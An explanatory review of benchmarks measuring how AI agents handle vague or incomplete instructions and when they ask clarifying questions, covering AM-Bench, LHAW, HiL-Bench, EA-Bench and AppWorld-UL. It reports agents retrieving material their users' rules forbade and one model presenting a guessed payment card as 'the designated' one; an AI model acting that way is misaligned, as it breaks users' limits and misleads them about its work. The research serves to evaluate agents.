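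It is reasonable to expect a cautious agent not to open anything it doesn't need, whatever the instruction suggests. By that standard, the result shows how readily agents open material that a tool's description presents as useful, but not that they ignore their users' rules. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test of whether they do. In the meeting task, that version still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but it describes the packet as something the agent uses to complete the submission. Compliance across all tasks with ambiguous constraints was 46.6%.

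The completion score has a similar problem because it counts required steps as well as the result. In a task on website access logs, GPT-5.6 Sol's report passed the output checks, but the model still failed the task because it hadn't listed its tools first and had used a preview dashboard.

Finally, agents get no reply when they ask a question. When the file-counting task has no goal, asking is clearly the best response, but the run counts as a failure unless the agent also guesses that the user wants a line count. Going by the published rates, agents asked a question in about a third of the failed runs with missing goals. The failures behind the 12.5% success rate therefore include both agents that guessed wrongly and agents that rightly asked but got no answer.

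### How the rankings change

AM-Bench's rankings are more useful than its absolute scores because every model faced the same flawed tests. The table shows success with complete instructions, average success over the six damaged versions, and pass^3 on those versions.

| Model | Complete instructions | Damaged instructions | Damaged, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
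| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models rank highest with complete instructions and lowest with damaged ones. Unanswered questions don't explain the low ranking, because the GPT models asked questions in 13% and 7% of the damaged runs, while the other three models asked in 15% to 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the damaged instructions, which the researchers then reviewed, but this evidently gave it no great advantage.

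The new ranking may partly reflect luck. When an instruction has several reasonable readings, a model scores well if its usual reading happens to match the one the researchers intended. An equally sensible model that usually picks another could score lower. Still, a buyer who expects vague requests shouldn't assume that the model that ranks first on clear tasks will also rank first on vague ones.

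The models' ranking also depends on the measure. With damaged instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash has the highest average success rate, but GLM-5.3 more often succeeds in all three runs of a task. With ambiguous constraints, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate is 5 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate is nearly 13 points lower because it breaks more rules.

Changing the harness can help one model and hurt another. With damaged instructions, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 17.6% to 26.2% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 24.3% to 16.2%. NanoBot had the lowest average success rate of the four harnesses, yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest rate of all 20 model-harness combinations, at 30.6%.

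The harness also strongly affected how often agents asked questions. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the damaged runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its NullClaw runs and 3.0% of its OpenClaw runs. A study that uses only one harness therefore can't establish how inclined a model is to ask.

### Calculated gains from asking

Since nobody answered the agents' questions, Huang and colleagues estimate what answers would have achieved. For each run, they calculate

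estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the share of successful runs when the same model and harness received the complete version of the task. If an agent asked a question and failed, but solved the complete version in two runs out of three, its score changes from 0 to 0.67. Runs without a question keep their original result.

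This raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when context is missing. When constraints are missing, success rises only from zero to 3.2%, because agents hardly ever asked about them. The estimate also changes the order of the harnesses, moving NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex, OpenAI's harness, to 6.4 points ahead.

These gains are probably overestimated for the runs in which agents asked questions. The formula assumes that one question, however narrow, yields all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also ignores any rules the agent broke before it asked. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure conversations that continue after an answer. DRIFT-BENCH gives a reason for caution, since agents there recovered less than half of their losses on operating-system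 and database tasks even though they could question a user who knew the original request.

The estimate is more useful for showing where agents don't ask questions. When the instructions left out goals, agents asked questions in 37% of the failures that full information could have repaired, compared with 4% when the instructions left out constraints. Better answers from users can't help with the remaining 96% of repairable failures with missing constraints, because the agents didn't ask anything.

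### Vague questions to deep research agents

Wen and colleagues apply the method to deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. To degrade questions realistically, they first collected queries that three junior researchers had rewritten after an unsatisfactory report. They compared 176 pairs of first and final queries and found that the first most often lacked scope (such as a time or place), precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. They then used a model to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results.

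A language model grades the reports, mainly by whether they cover the points that the complete question calls for. Removing all three kinds of detail lowered the three agents' scores by 60% to 65% on ResearchQA, 26% to 53% on ScholarQA-Bench and 40% to 45% on DeepResearch Bench. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms usually lowered scores substantially, while removing only the preferences lowered them less.

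For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often after the instructions were degraded as before. A report can therefore be well sourced and still answer the wrong question. One question was about the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil removal. When the question left out the surgery, the report was mainly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

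Some of these losses were unavoidable. In another question, the name of a fungus species became "a fungus", and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Searching could not reveal which species the user meant. Other changes did no harm. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", the agent still covered the original materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

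Wen and colleagues also classified the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user a question, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table gives the share of each response for questions with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | Benchmark | Asks | States an assumption | Shows no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
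| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Agents rarely asked for clarification, and usually showed no sign of noticing a gap in the instructions. Fewer of the words in their search queries came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training.

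"No awareness" isn't always the agent's fault. A question about how a base improves a mineral adsorbent makes sense as a general question, so an agent that hasn't read the original version has no reason to suspect that the user had a particular base in mind.

Agents that stated an assumption lost more of their score than agents that showed no awareness of a gap, in three of the four types of damaged question. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may notice mainly large gaps, which are harder to fill correctly. The score also gives no credit for disclosure, which can help the reader. If an agent states in its report that it assumed the bleeding was in the lungs, a surgeon asking about tonsils can see the mistake at once and ask again.

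## When a question is worth asking and how to score it

Agents given degraded instructions asked few questions, but that alone doesn't show they asked too few. Every question takes some of the user's time, and some gaps in the instructions barely affect the result. To judge an agent's questions, researchers need to compare how much each answer would improve the result with how much of the user's time it would take.

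### The value of an answer

Decision theorists worked out this comparison long before language models existed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, in a form it credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961):

net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking.

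The agent should ask if the net value is positive. If several questions qualify, it should ask the one with the highest net value.

Suppose a user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought two shirts that week. Returning the right shirt is worth 10, returning the wrong one is worth −20, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the two shirts are equally likely, guessing yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 on average. Asking yields 10 − 1 = 9, so the question has a net value of 14.

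If the agent has a reason to prefer one shirt, such as an email complaining about its fit, a guess is more likely to be right. A guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. The agent should guess only if this exceeds the 9 points it would get by asking, which requires p to be above 29/30, or about 97%.

More generally, guessing is better when

(1 − p) × (value if right − value if wrong) < cost of asking.

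The left side is the *expected regret* of guessing, the average loss from not knowing the right choice in advance. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask for clarification and when they act without asking.

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes, as these invented cases show:

| Task | Right | Wrong | Cost of asking | Guess if more than this sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
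| Return one of two shirts | 10 | −20 | 1 | 97% |
| The same return, while the user is in a meeting | 10 | −20 | 5 | 83% |
| Delete one of two folders that have no backup | 10 | −500 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Play one of two recordings of a song | 2 | 1 | 1 | Any level |

When a user asks for a song that has several recordings, the agent should always pick one and play it. The user can skip a recording in a second, which is less trouble than answering a question about it. Asking is therefore a mistake, even though the request is ambiguous.

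If nobody is available to answer, the agent can still stop, which is worth 0 if it has changed nothing. In the shirt example, stopping is better than guessing unless the agent is more than two-thirds sure of its guess. Most benchmarks instead give 1 for a correct result and 0 for either a wrong result or no result, so a guess never scores worse than stopping, however unlikely it is to be right.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

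The calculation holds only if the user always answers correctly. If the user names the wrong shirt one time in ten, asking yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 1 = 6, and the confidence needed to justify guessing falls from 97% to 87%. Asking is still far better than a coin toss in this case.

The rule also assumes that the agent can accurately estimate its chance of being right. An agent that estimates a 98% chance will guess, but if such guesses are right only 80% of the time, they score 4 on average, while asking would have scored 9. Overconfidence can therefore stop an agent from asking even if it follows the rule exactly.

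Putting a dollar amount on a question makes its downsides seem easier to measure than they are. Pu and colleagues list three: the user has to switch attention, the work may have to wait for a reply, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. How disruptive a question is also varies over a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites studies of people using computers in which the timing of an interruption affected how well they did their work.

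According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question isn't worth asking as a way to get information if no possible answer would change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its later options are. Permission matters separately from belief because an agent may know exactly which item the user wants and still need approval to pay a higher price. A question that fails this test might still be polite, which is a separate benefit.

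### SAGE-Agent and the choice among questions

A real request can have several gaps, so the agent also has to decide which question to ask. Suri, Mathur and colleagues built SAGE-Agent to make this choice by calculation, as described in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2025). They treat the user's intention as a hidden state that the agent can learn about from the user's answers.

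SAGE-Agent works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several tool calls that could fit the request, marking any argument it doesn't know.
2. The agent gives each candidate call a probability. An argument stated in the request counts as certain. An unknown argument with n possible values gets a certainty of 1/n, and one with unlimited possible values gets a tiny fixed number. The agent multiplies these certainties together, as if the arguments were independent.
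3. The language model proposes questions about the unknown arguments.
4. The agent scores each question, asks the best one and uses the answer to rule out values.
5. It makes the most probable call when it is confident enough, when no remaining question scores well enough or when it has used up its allowance of questions.

The score starts from the *expected value of perfect information*, which here is the expected rise in the probability of choosing the right call. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two shirts to return or which of three refund methods to use. It has six equally likely candidates, so its best guess is right with probability 1/6. Learning the shirt leaves three candidates and raises that probability to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. Learning the refund method leaves two candidates and raises it to 1/2, a gain of 1/3.

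By this measure, the agent should ask about the refund method first. A user might well disagree, since a refund to the wrong card is probably less annoying than losing the wrong shirt. The calculation can't account for this difference because Suri and colleagues' reward is 1 for the call the user wanted and 0 for every other call. *Value of Information* criticises earlier methods for the same omission and includes the stakes of each task in the agent's utility.

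The score also subtracts 0.5 for each earlier question about the same argument. The first question about any argument incurs no penalty, so the penalty discourages repetition but doesn't account for the burden of interrupting someone.

### Results on ClarifyBench

To test SAGE-Agent, Suri and colleagues created ClarifyBench, which has 716 samples and 92 tools for documents, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and files. Some requests are complete, some are ambiguous and some are infeasible. For the document tasks, they took tool calls from real interactions, hid up to three arguments, and had GPT-4o write five requests that omitted them. A human annotator then chose the best one. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and follows up with related requests, and the grader compares the agent's tool calls with the correct ones.

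The table compares SAGE-Agent with the most accurate of four alternative methods on each type of request. All of them used GPT-4o.

| Request | Correct calls, SAGE-Agent | Correct calls, best alternative | Questions, SAGE-Agent | Questions, same alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 59.7% | 55.7% | 1.39 | 2.56 |
| Complete | 71.7% | 68.1% | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Infeasible | 67.3% | 65.3% | 1.26 | 2.63 |

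SAGE-Agent roughly halved the number of questions and was slightly more accurate. Suri and colleagues report a relative gain of 7–39% on ambiguous requests, which is 4 percentage points over the best alternative and 17 over the weakest. With the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B, SAGE-Agent led the best alternative by only 2 points.

SAGE-Agent's gain was almost as large on complete requests as on ambiguous ones, so some of it probably came from listing candidate calls and checking their arguments, which helps even when nothing is missing. SAGE-Agent also asked roughly one question per complete request, when ideally it would ask none.

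The effect of the repetition penalty is easier to isolate because Suri and colleagues changed nothing else. On 70 samples of each type, adding the penalty reduced the number of questions by 18% to 27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%. The agent had evidently been asking about some things twice, with little effect on accuracy.

### Question precision, recall and Ask-F1

Researchers who compare agents seldom know what an error or an interruption would cost a particular user. Many count questions instead. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues keep a list of the gaps they put into each task and define two measures:

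- *Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that address a gap on the list.
- *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent resolves by asking.

*Ask-F1* combines them as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't make up for dozens of useless questions by finding most of the gaps.

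However, Ask-F1 can rank an agent that fails a task above one that passes it. On the five-gap task, an agent that asks one good question and then guesses the rest has 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that resolves all five gaps with 50 questions has an Ask-F1 of only 18%. Trinh and colleagues design their tasks so that an agent must resolve every gap to pass, so only the second agent can pass. They therefore report the pass rate as well.

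*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) defines precision and recall differently. Precision is the share of runs with a question in which the task was underspecified, and recall is the share of underspecified runs in which the agent asked. These measures require some fully specified tasks, so they can detect an agent that asks when nothing is missing. Ask-F1 can't detect this because every HiL-Bench task has three to five gaps. However, the paper's measures give an agent full credit for a useless question as long as the task was underspecified.

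An agent can also ask a good question and then fail to use the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore reports how often an agent asked the right question and how often it asked the right question and then made progress. Both rates cover only the points where the agent asked a question, so an agent that rarely asks can score well on them.

### Requiring every necessary question

AppWorld-UL uses a stricter rule for success. A run passes only if the final state satisfies every test and the agent asked every required question about K, the set of facts that only the user holds, so an agent that returns the right shirt by luck fails. Chen and colleagues also report a version that counts a scenario as solved only if the agent passes all of its variations.

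The rule depends on deciding correctly which questions are required. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user forgot to invite one of several coworkers to a celebration and wants the agent to confirm which one. K contains answers about five people, and only Brian Ritter is the forgotten guest. An agent that asks about him first has no reason to ask about the other four, so a rule that required all five questions would wrongly fail it.

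### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues measure efficiency in LHAW by dividing the improvement that comes from letting agents ask by the number of questions they asked:

gain per question = (score with a user − score without a user) / number of questions.

The gain per question is the rise in score divided by the total number of questions asked across the whole batch of runs. In one batch of 300 runs, agents asked 124 questions and their score rose by 16.7 percentage points, a gain of 0.13 points per question. If the agents behaved identically on twice as many tasks, they would ask twice as many questions for the same percentage-point rise, halving the gain per question. The measure therefore works for comparing agents on one fixed set of runs, but not across benchmarks of different sizes.

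Gain per question also favours agents that ask only the easiest questions. Suppose one agent asks 10 questions and gains 10 points, while another asks 30 and gains 20. The first has the higher gain per question (1 point compared with about 0.67), but its user ends up with fewer finished tasks. The second agent asked 20 more questions for 10 more points, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how much a finished task is worth and how much a question burdens the user. Pu and colleagues leave this full calculation to future work.

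### Two runs under five rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A user wants to return a shirt, and the agent needs three facts: which shirt, which refund method and which drop-off point. Each has two equally likely possible answers, any error makes the whole return wrong, and the values are the same as before (10, −20 and 1 per question).

In the lucky run, the agent asks about the shirt and the refund method, asks two questions that don't matter, and guesses the drop-off point correctly. In the thorough run, it asks about all three facts, plus five questions that don't matter. Both returns are correct. To calculate the gain per question, assume the agent would have failed without a user, so each run counts as a gain of 100 points.

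| Rule | Lucky run | Thorough run |
|---|---|---|
| Final state only | Pass | Pass |
| Ask-F1 | 57% (precision 50%, recall 67%) | 55% (precision 38%, recall 100%) |
| AppWorld-UL's success rule | Fail | Pass |
| Gain per question | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Value to the user, as it turned out | 6 | 2 |
| Value to the user, on average over many such runs | −9 | 2 |

The lucky run scores higher on Ask-F1 and gain per question. It was also better for this user, who answered four fewer questions and still got the right result. But an agent that behaves this way will choose the wrong drop-off point half the time, and on average it leaves its users worse off than if it had done nothing. Only AppWorld-UL's rule and the average value rank the thorough run higher.

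If the agent in the thorough run had asked 12 unnecessary questions, its value to the user would have been −5, but it would still have passed under AppWorld-UL's rule.

### Whether extra questions should lower the score

Chen and colleagues ignore extra questions when they judge whether an agent succeeded. Their tasks often have several valid solutions, so an agent may reasonably ask about something outside K, and nobody could list every reasonable question in advance. They report precision separately.

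Trinh and colleagues point out that using an agent that asks 50 questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Without a penalty, an agent could reach high recall by asking about everything. They compare each question with the list of gaps. A question that matches none of them gets the fixed reply "irrelevant question" and lowers the agent's precision.

Each gap on HiL-Bench's list has to meet seven criteria, and human auditors review every task in five or six rounds. But these criteria mainly establish that the listed gaps are real, and they can't show that every other question is a waste of time. An engineer might sensibly ask whether anyone else depends on a function before changing it, and HiL-Bench would count that question as irrelevant if the answer turned out not to matter.

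Each choice suits its benchmark. A closed list is defensible in HiL-Bench because the benchmark's gaps have definite answers that the agent can't find or guess. Agents have more legitimate reasons to ask questions in a wide-open environment such as AppWorld-UL's.

An explicit penalty per question would be easier to interpret than either rule. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that help people, subtracts a set penalty for each question from the average quality of the help. With a penalty of zero, only the help counts, and readers can raise the penalty to see when the ranking changes. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also reports the burden of interaction, along with penalties for redundant or unsupported questions. However, its measure of burden mainly reflects the number of tokens the assistant uses, and a short question can take a user a long time to answer.

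### Correct results without the necessary facts

*EA-Bench* measures both unnecessary questions and lucky guesses. It has 63 base tasks adapted from AppWorld-UL and two collections of office work, WorkBench and JobBench. Each task has one complete version, and another 169 versions are faulty, which makes 232 conditions. The faults are missing facts, distracting material, conflicting statements and mixtures of these. The designers selected the conditions from 792 candidates using automated checks and a review by experts, who removed faults that real users would be unlikely to produce.

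They tested nine models once on each condition. A simulated user answered questions from a fixed set of facts. For each run on the easier tasks, they calculated a request gap:

request gap = number of facts the agent requested − smallest number it needed to request.

The smallest number accounts for answers that make other questions unnecessary, which avoids the problem with the five coworkers. A positive gap means the agent asked for too much. In one run, OpenAI's Astra asked whether a credit had been applied to a bill, although a file already showed that it was in effect. For all nine models, the average gap in failed runs was negative, so agents that failed had typically asked for too little.

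The designers also report two scores. The total score counts every correct result. The *grounded* score counts a correct result only if the agent had obtained the facts it depended on from the user or the files. On the 33 easier tasks, faulty instructions lowered the total score by 5.3 to 24.5 percentage points and the grounded score by 5.9 to 40.4 points, depending on the model.

About 144 of the 635 successful runs on these tasks with faulty instructions (22.7%) were ungrounded. The designers describe this as guessing, and some of these agents did choose a value that only the user could confirm. But the figure also includes agents that gave the right answer without reading every relevant file, so it does not measure only failures to ask.

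The share of ungrounded successes varied widely between models. The table gives success rates on the easier tasks for the four best models.

| Model | Complete instructions | Faulty instructions, total | Faulty instructions, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 88% | 81% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 71% | 53% |
| HY4 | 97% | 71% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 46% |

Kimi K3 solved every task with complete instructions, but Astra did better when the instructions had faults. Almost all of Astra's successes were grounded. A buyer who looked only at the complete tasks would rank Astra third of these four. Each condition was run only once, so small differences could be chance, but the 27-point gap between Astra's and Kimi K3's grounded scores is large.

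The type of fault mattered too. Compared with complete versions of the same tasks, missing facts lowered the average total score by 19 points, conflicts by 15 and mixtures by 28. Distracting material had no clear effect on success, which makes sense because the agent still had every fact it needed. Across all faults, agents made 14% to 72% more tool calls, depending on the model, and requested 1.4 facts per run on average, up from almost none.

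Some guesses failed but still looked authoritative. In one shopping task, it was unclear which of the user's cards to charge. HY4 charged one without asking and reported that it had used "the designated Discover card", which gave the user no reason to suspect a guess. In another task, GPT-5.5 had to buy camping supplies, and it was unclear whether to count some sleeping pads that a friend had conditionally promised to bring. It didn't count them and ordered four pads. Both models passed the complete versions of these tasks.

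The 30 harder tasks, which involve databases and long documents, provide little evidence about the effect of faulty instructions. Astra scored 54% on the complete versions and no other model exceeded 18%, so most models' scores had little room to fall. No model except Astra asked the user for a fact on any of these tasks, even when a necessary one was missing.

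## Experiments in which agents can ask for missing information

When researchers remove necessary information from an instruction and give the agent nobody to ask, the agent fails whether it guesses wrong or asks a question. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 add a simulated user who knows the missing facts and supplies them if the agent asks. If researchers also test the agents with complete instructions, they can measure how much of the lost performance the agents recover by asking. They can also check whether the remaining loss comes from questions the agents never asked or from answers they didn't use. Newer models have since replaced all the models in these experiments.

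### How LHAW decides which gaps matter

LHAW, which Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released in February 2026, takes clear tasks from TheAgentCompany, SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas and removes one or two pieces of information from each. It uses only tasks that agents can do when nothing is missing. On SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas, each of three reference models had to solve the original task at least once in three runs. TheAgentCompany's tasks are harder, so the models only had to pass half of the checkpoints on average.

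A language model chooses what to remove from the instructions by rating how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could recover the right one. One task requires a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells and specifies the exact colour code. The altered version requires the agent to change the headers' colour but doesn't specify which colour to use.

A model's opinion that a detail matters doesn't prove that it does. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each damaged version, or *variant*, and sorted the variants by the results:

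- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds, so the agent evidently worked out the missing detail.

To filter out variants that have become different tasks, another model checks the cases in which all the runs fail in the same way.

Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become different tasks. The final benchmark has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. The researchers sampled from each class to get the mix they wanted, so these proportions don't show how often a missing detail matters.

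Results also depend on how a detail is removed. In a test on TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the variants when the detail was deleted, but only 19% when a vague phrase such as "a specific shade of blue" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to guess confidently, while an obvious omission is easier to notice. The final benchmark uses deletion, so it may underestimate how much vague wording hurts performance.

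### GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on LHAW

Agents could question a simulated user who had both versions of the instruction. The agents' prompt included warnings that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The results therefore show how often agents ask after a warning, and agents might ask less often without one.

The table gives pass@3 for some of the models, along with the share of runs in which they asked a question.

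| Source of tasks | Model | Complete | Damaged, no user | Damaged, with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
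| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask a user recovered more than half of the points these models lost when details were missing. It helped more when more was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 13 points when one detail was missing and 42 points when two were.

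On MCP-Atlas, no model that could ask for missing information matched its own score with complete instructions. However, the 100% scores that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got with complete instructions are slightly misleading, because both were among the reference models and the researchers kept only tasks that the reference models had solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a reference model, scored 87%. The other two would probably also score below 100% in new runs.

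The SWE-Bench Pro results seem to show two good strategies. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11%, gained nothing, and still scored 79%. The picture changes when the variants are separated by class:

| SWE-Bench Pro variants | GPT-5.2: complete | No user | With user | Sonnet 4.5: complete | No user | With user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 outcome-critical | 72% | 0% | 71% | 96% | 45% | 48% |
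| 34 divergent | 84% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| 35 benign | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Without a user, GPT-5.2 failed every outcome-critical variant and solved all the others. This perfect split strongly suggests that GPT-5.2's own runs determined the labels. If so, its 69% is just the share of variants that the researchers chose from the other two classes, and comparing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 79% is unfair.

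Luck also affects these labels. If an agent solves a damaged task in 30% of its runs, it will fail three runs in a row about 34% of the time, and the task will look outcome-critical. In three new runs, it would succeed at least once about 66% of the time without asking for information. Some of GPT-5.2's rise from 0% to 71% could therefore be luck. Luck works in the other direction on the 69 variants GPT-5.2 solved, so the net effect on the 22-point gain is unclear.

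The scores with a user are a better basis for comparing the two models. On the outcome-critical variants, GPT-5.2 did about as well as it did with complete instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only half as many as with complete instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall 79% mainly reflects the fact that most of the gaps in this set didn't need a question, so it isn't evidence that the model knew which ones did.

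### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested whether agents ask less when questions burden the user more. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, adding one of three notes about the user to its prompt. The first note describes a supervisor who is waiting to answer questions and includes an instruction not to guess. The second describes a user who is working on other things but is available. The third describes an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

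| User | Questions in 300 runs | Rise in average checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available user | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor. It also asked more when the missing information mattered more. Questions per run ranged from 0.99 on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor to 0.22 on benign variants with the executive.

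The extra questions had diminishing returns. Without a note, the agent asked 62 more questions and scored 6.6 points higher than with the executive note. With the supervisor note, it asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. A developer could evidently reduce interruptions with one sentence in the prompt, though the agent would complete less work. However, the notes also include instructions on when to guess, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would respond to the user's schedule alone.

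### Gaps that appear during the work

In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues, also at Scale AI, released HiL-Bench. It has 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent answers by writing a database query. Trained annotators put 1,131 gaps into these tasks, nearly four per task. Of these gaps, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One database task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database or its documentation defines "quick".

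The gaps are meant to become visible only as the agent works. To check this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and someone it could ask for missing information, but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. This is good evidence that an agent that asked all its questions before starting work would miss most of the gaps.

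A language model plays the human expert and decides whether each question targets a listed gap. A question can resolve only one gap, even if it covers two. Compared with human labels, the model's decisions had 97% precision and 91% recall.

The table gives pass@3 when all the answers are supplied and when agents can ask questions. It also gives the share of gaps that agents resolved and the share of their questions that targeted a gap.

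| Tasks | Model | All answers supplied | Can ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61% | 54% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59% | 36% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 23% | 54% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14% | 55% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 35% | 26% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36% | 48% |
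| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27% | 52% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 24% | 57% |

When agents could ask questions, the best scores were 39.3% on database tasks and 9.4% on coding tasks. (The paper's text gives 38% and 12%, which don't match its results table.) These are steep falls, but the pass rate understates the agents' judgment on individual gaps because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14% of runs.

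Models with similarly low scores had different problems. On coding tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.5 questions per task, so it couldn't have resolved most of the gaps even if every question had been perfect. Encouraging it to ask more might help. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average number of gaps, but about three-quarters of its questions didn't address any of the listed gaps, so it needs to ask better ones.

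### Choices, obstacles and approvals in AppWorld-UL

AppWorld-UL, published in July 2026, covers more reasons to contact the user. Chen and colleagues modified tasks by hand, spending about six hours on each modification. They made 102 tasks that are underspecified, 102 that are infeasible and 102 that require the user's approval, plus 210 that combine two or three of these conditions. Each task had to have a reference solution that passed using the user's answers.

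One combined task includes a user whose first answer is wrong, which few benchmarks do. The user wants to return a recent order but has placed several. When the agent asks which to return, the user says the last 32, although the account has fewer than that. The agent has to point this out, learn that the user meant the last four, and then get approval for each gift-wrapped item.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks when it wrote code to operate the apps and 27.3% when it called functions directly. It scored 62% on infeasible tasks, 61% on approvals, 50% on underspecified tasks and 36% on combinations. As in LHAW, the prompt encouraged questions, in this case by instructing agents to ask for help instead of making assumptions.

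Chen and colleagues then ran GPT-5.5 in two more conditions. In one, the simulated user refused to provide any information. In the other, the agent received all of the user's answers at the start.

| Tasks | User withholds answers | User answers | Agent told everything | Necessary questions asked when the user answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% | 51% |
| Infeasible | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% | 80% |
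| Approval needed | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% | 75% |
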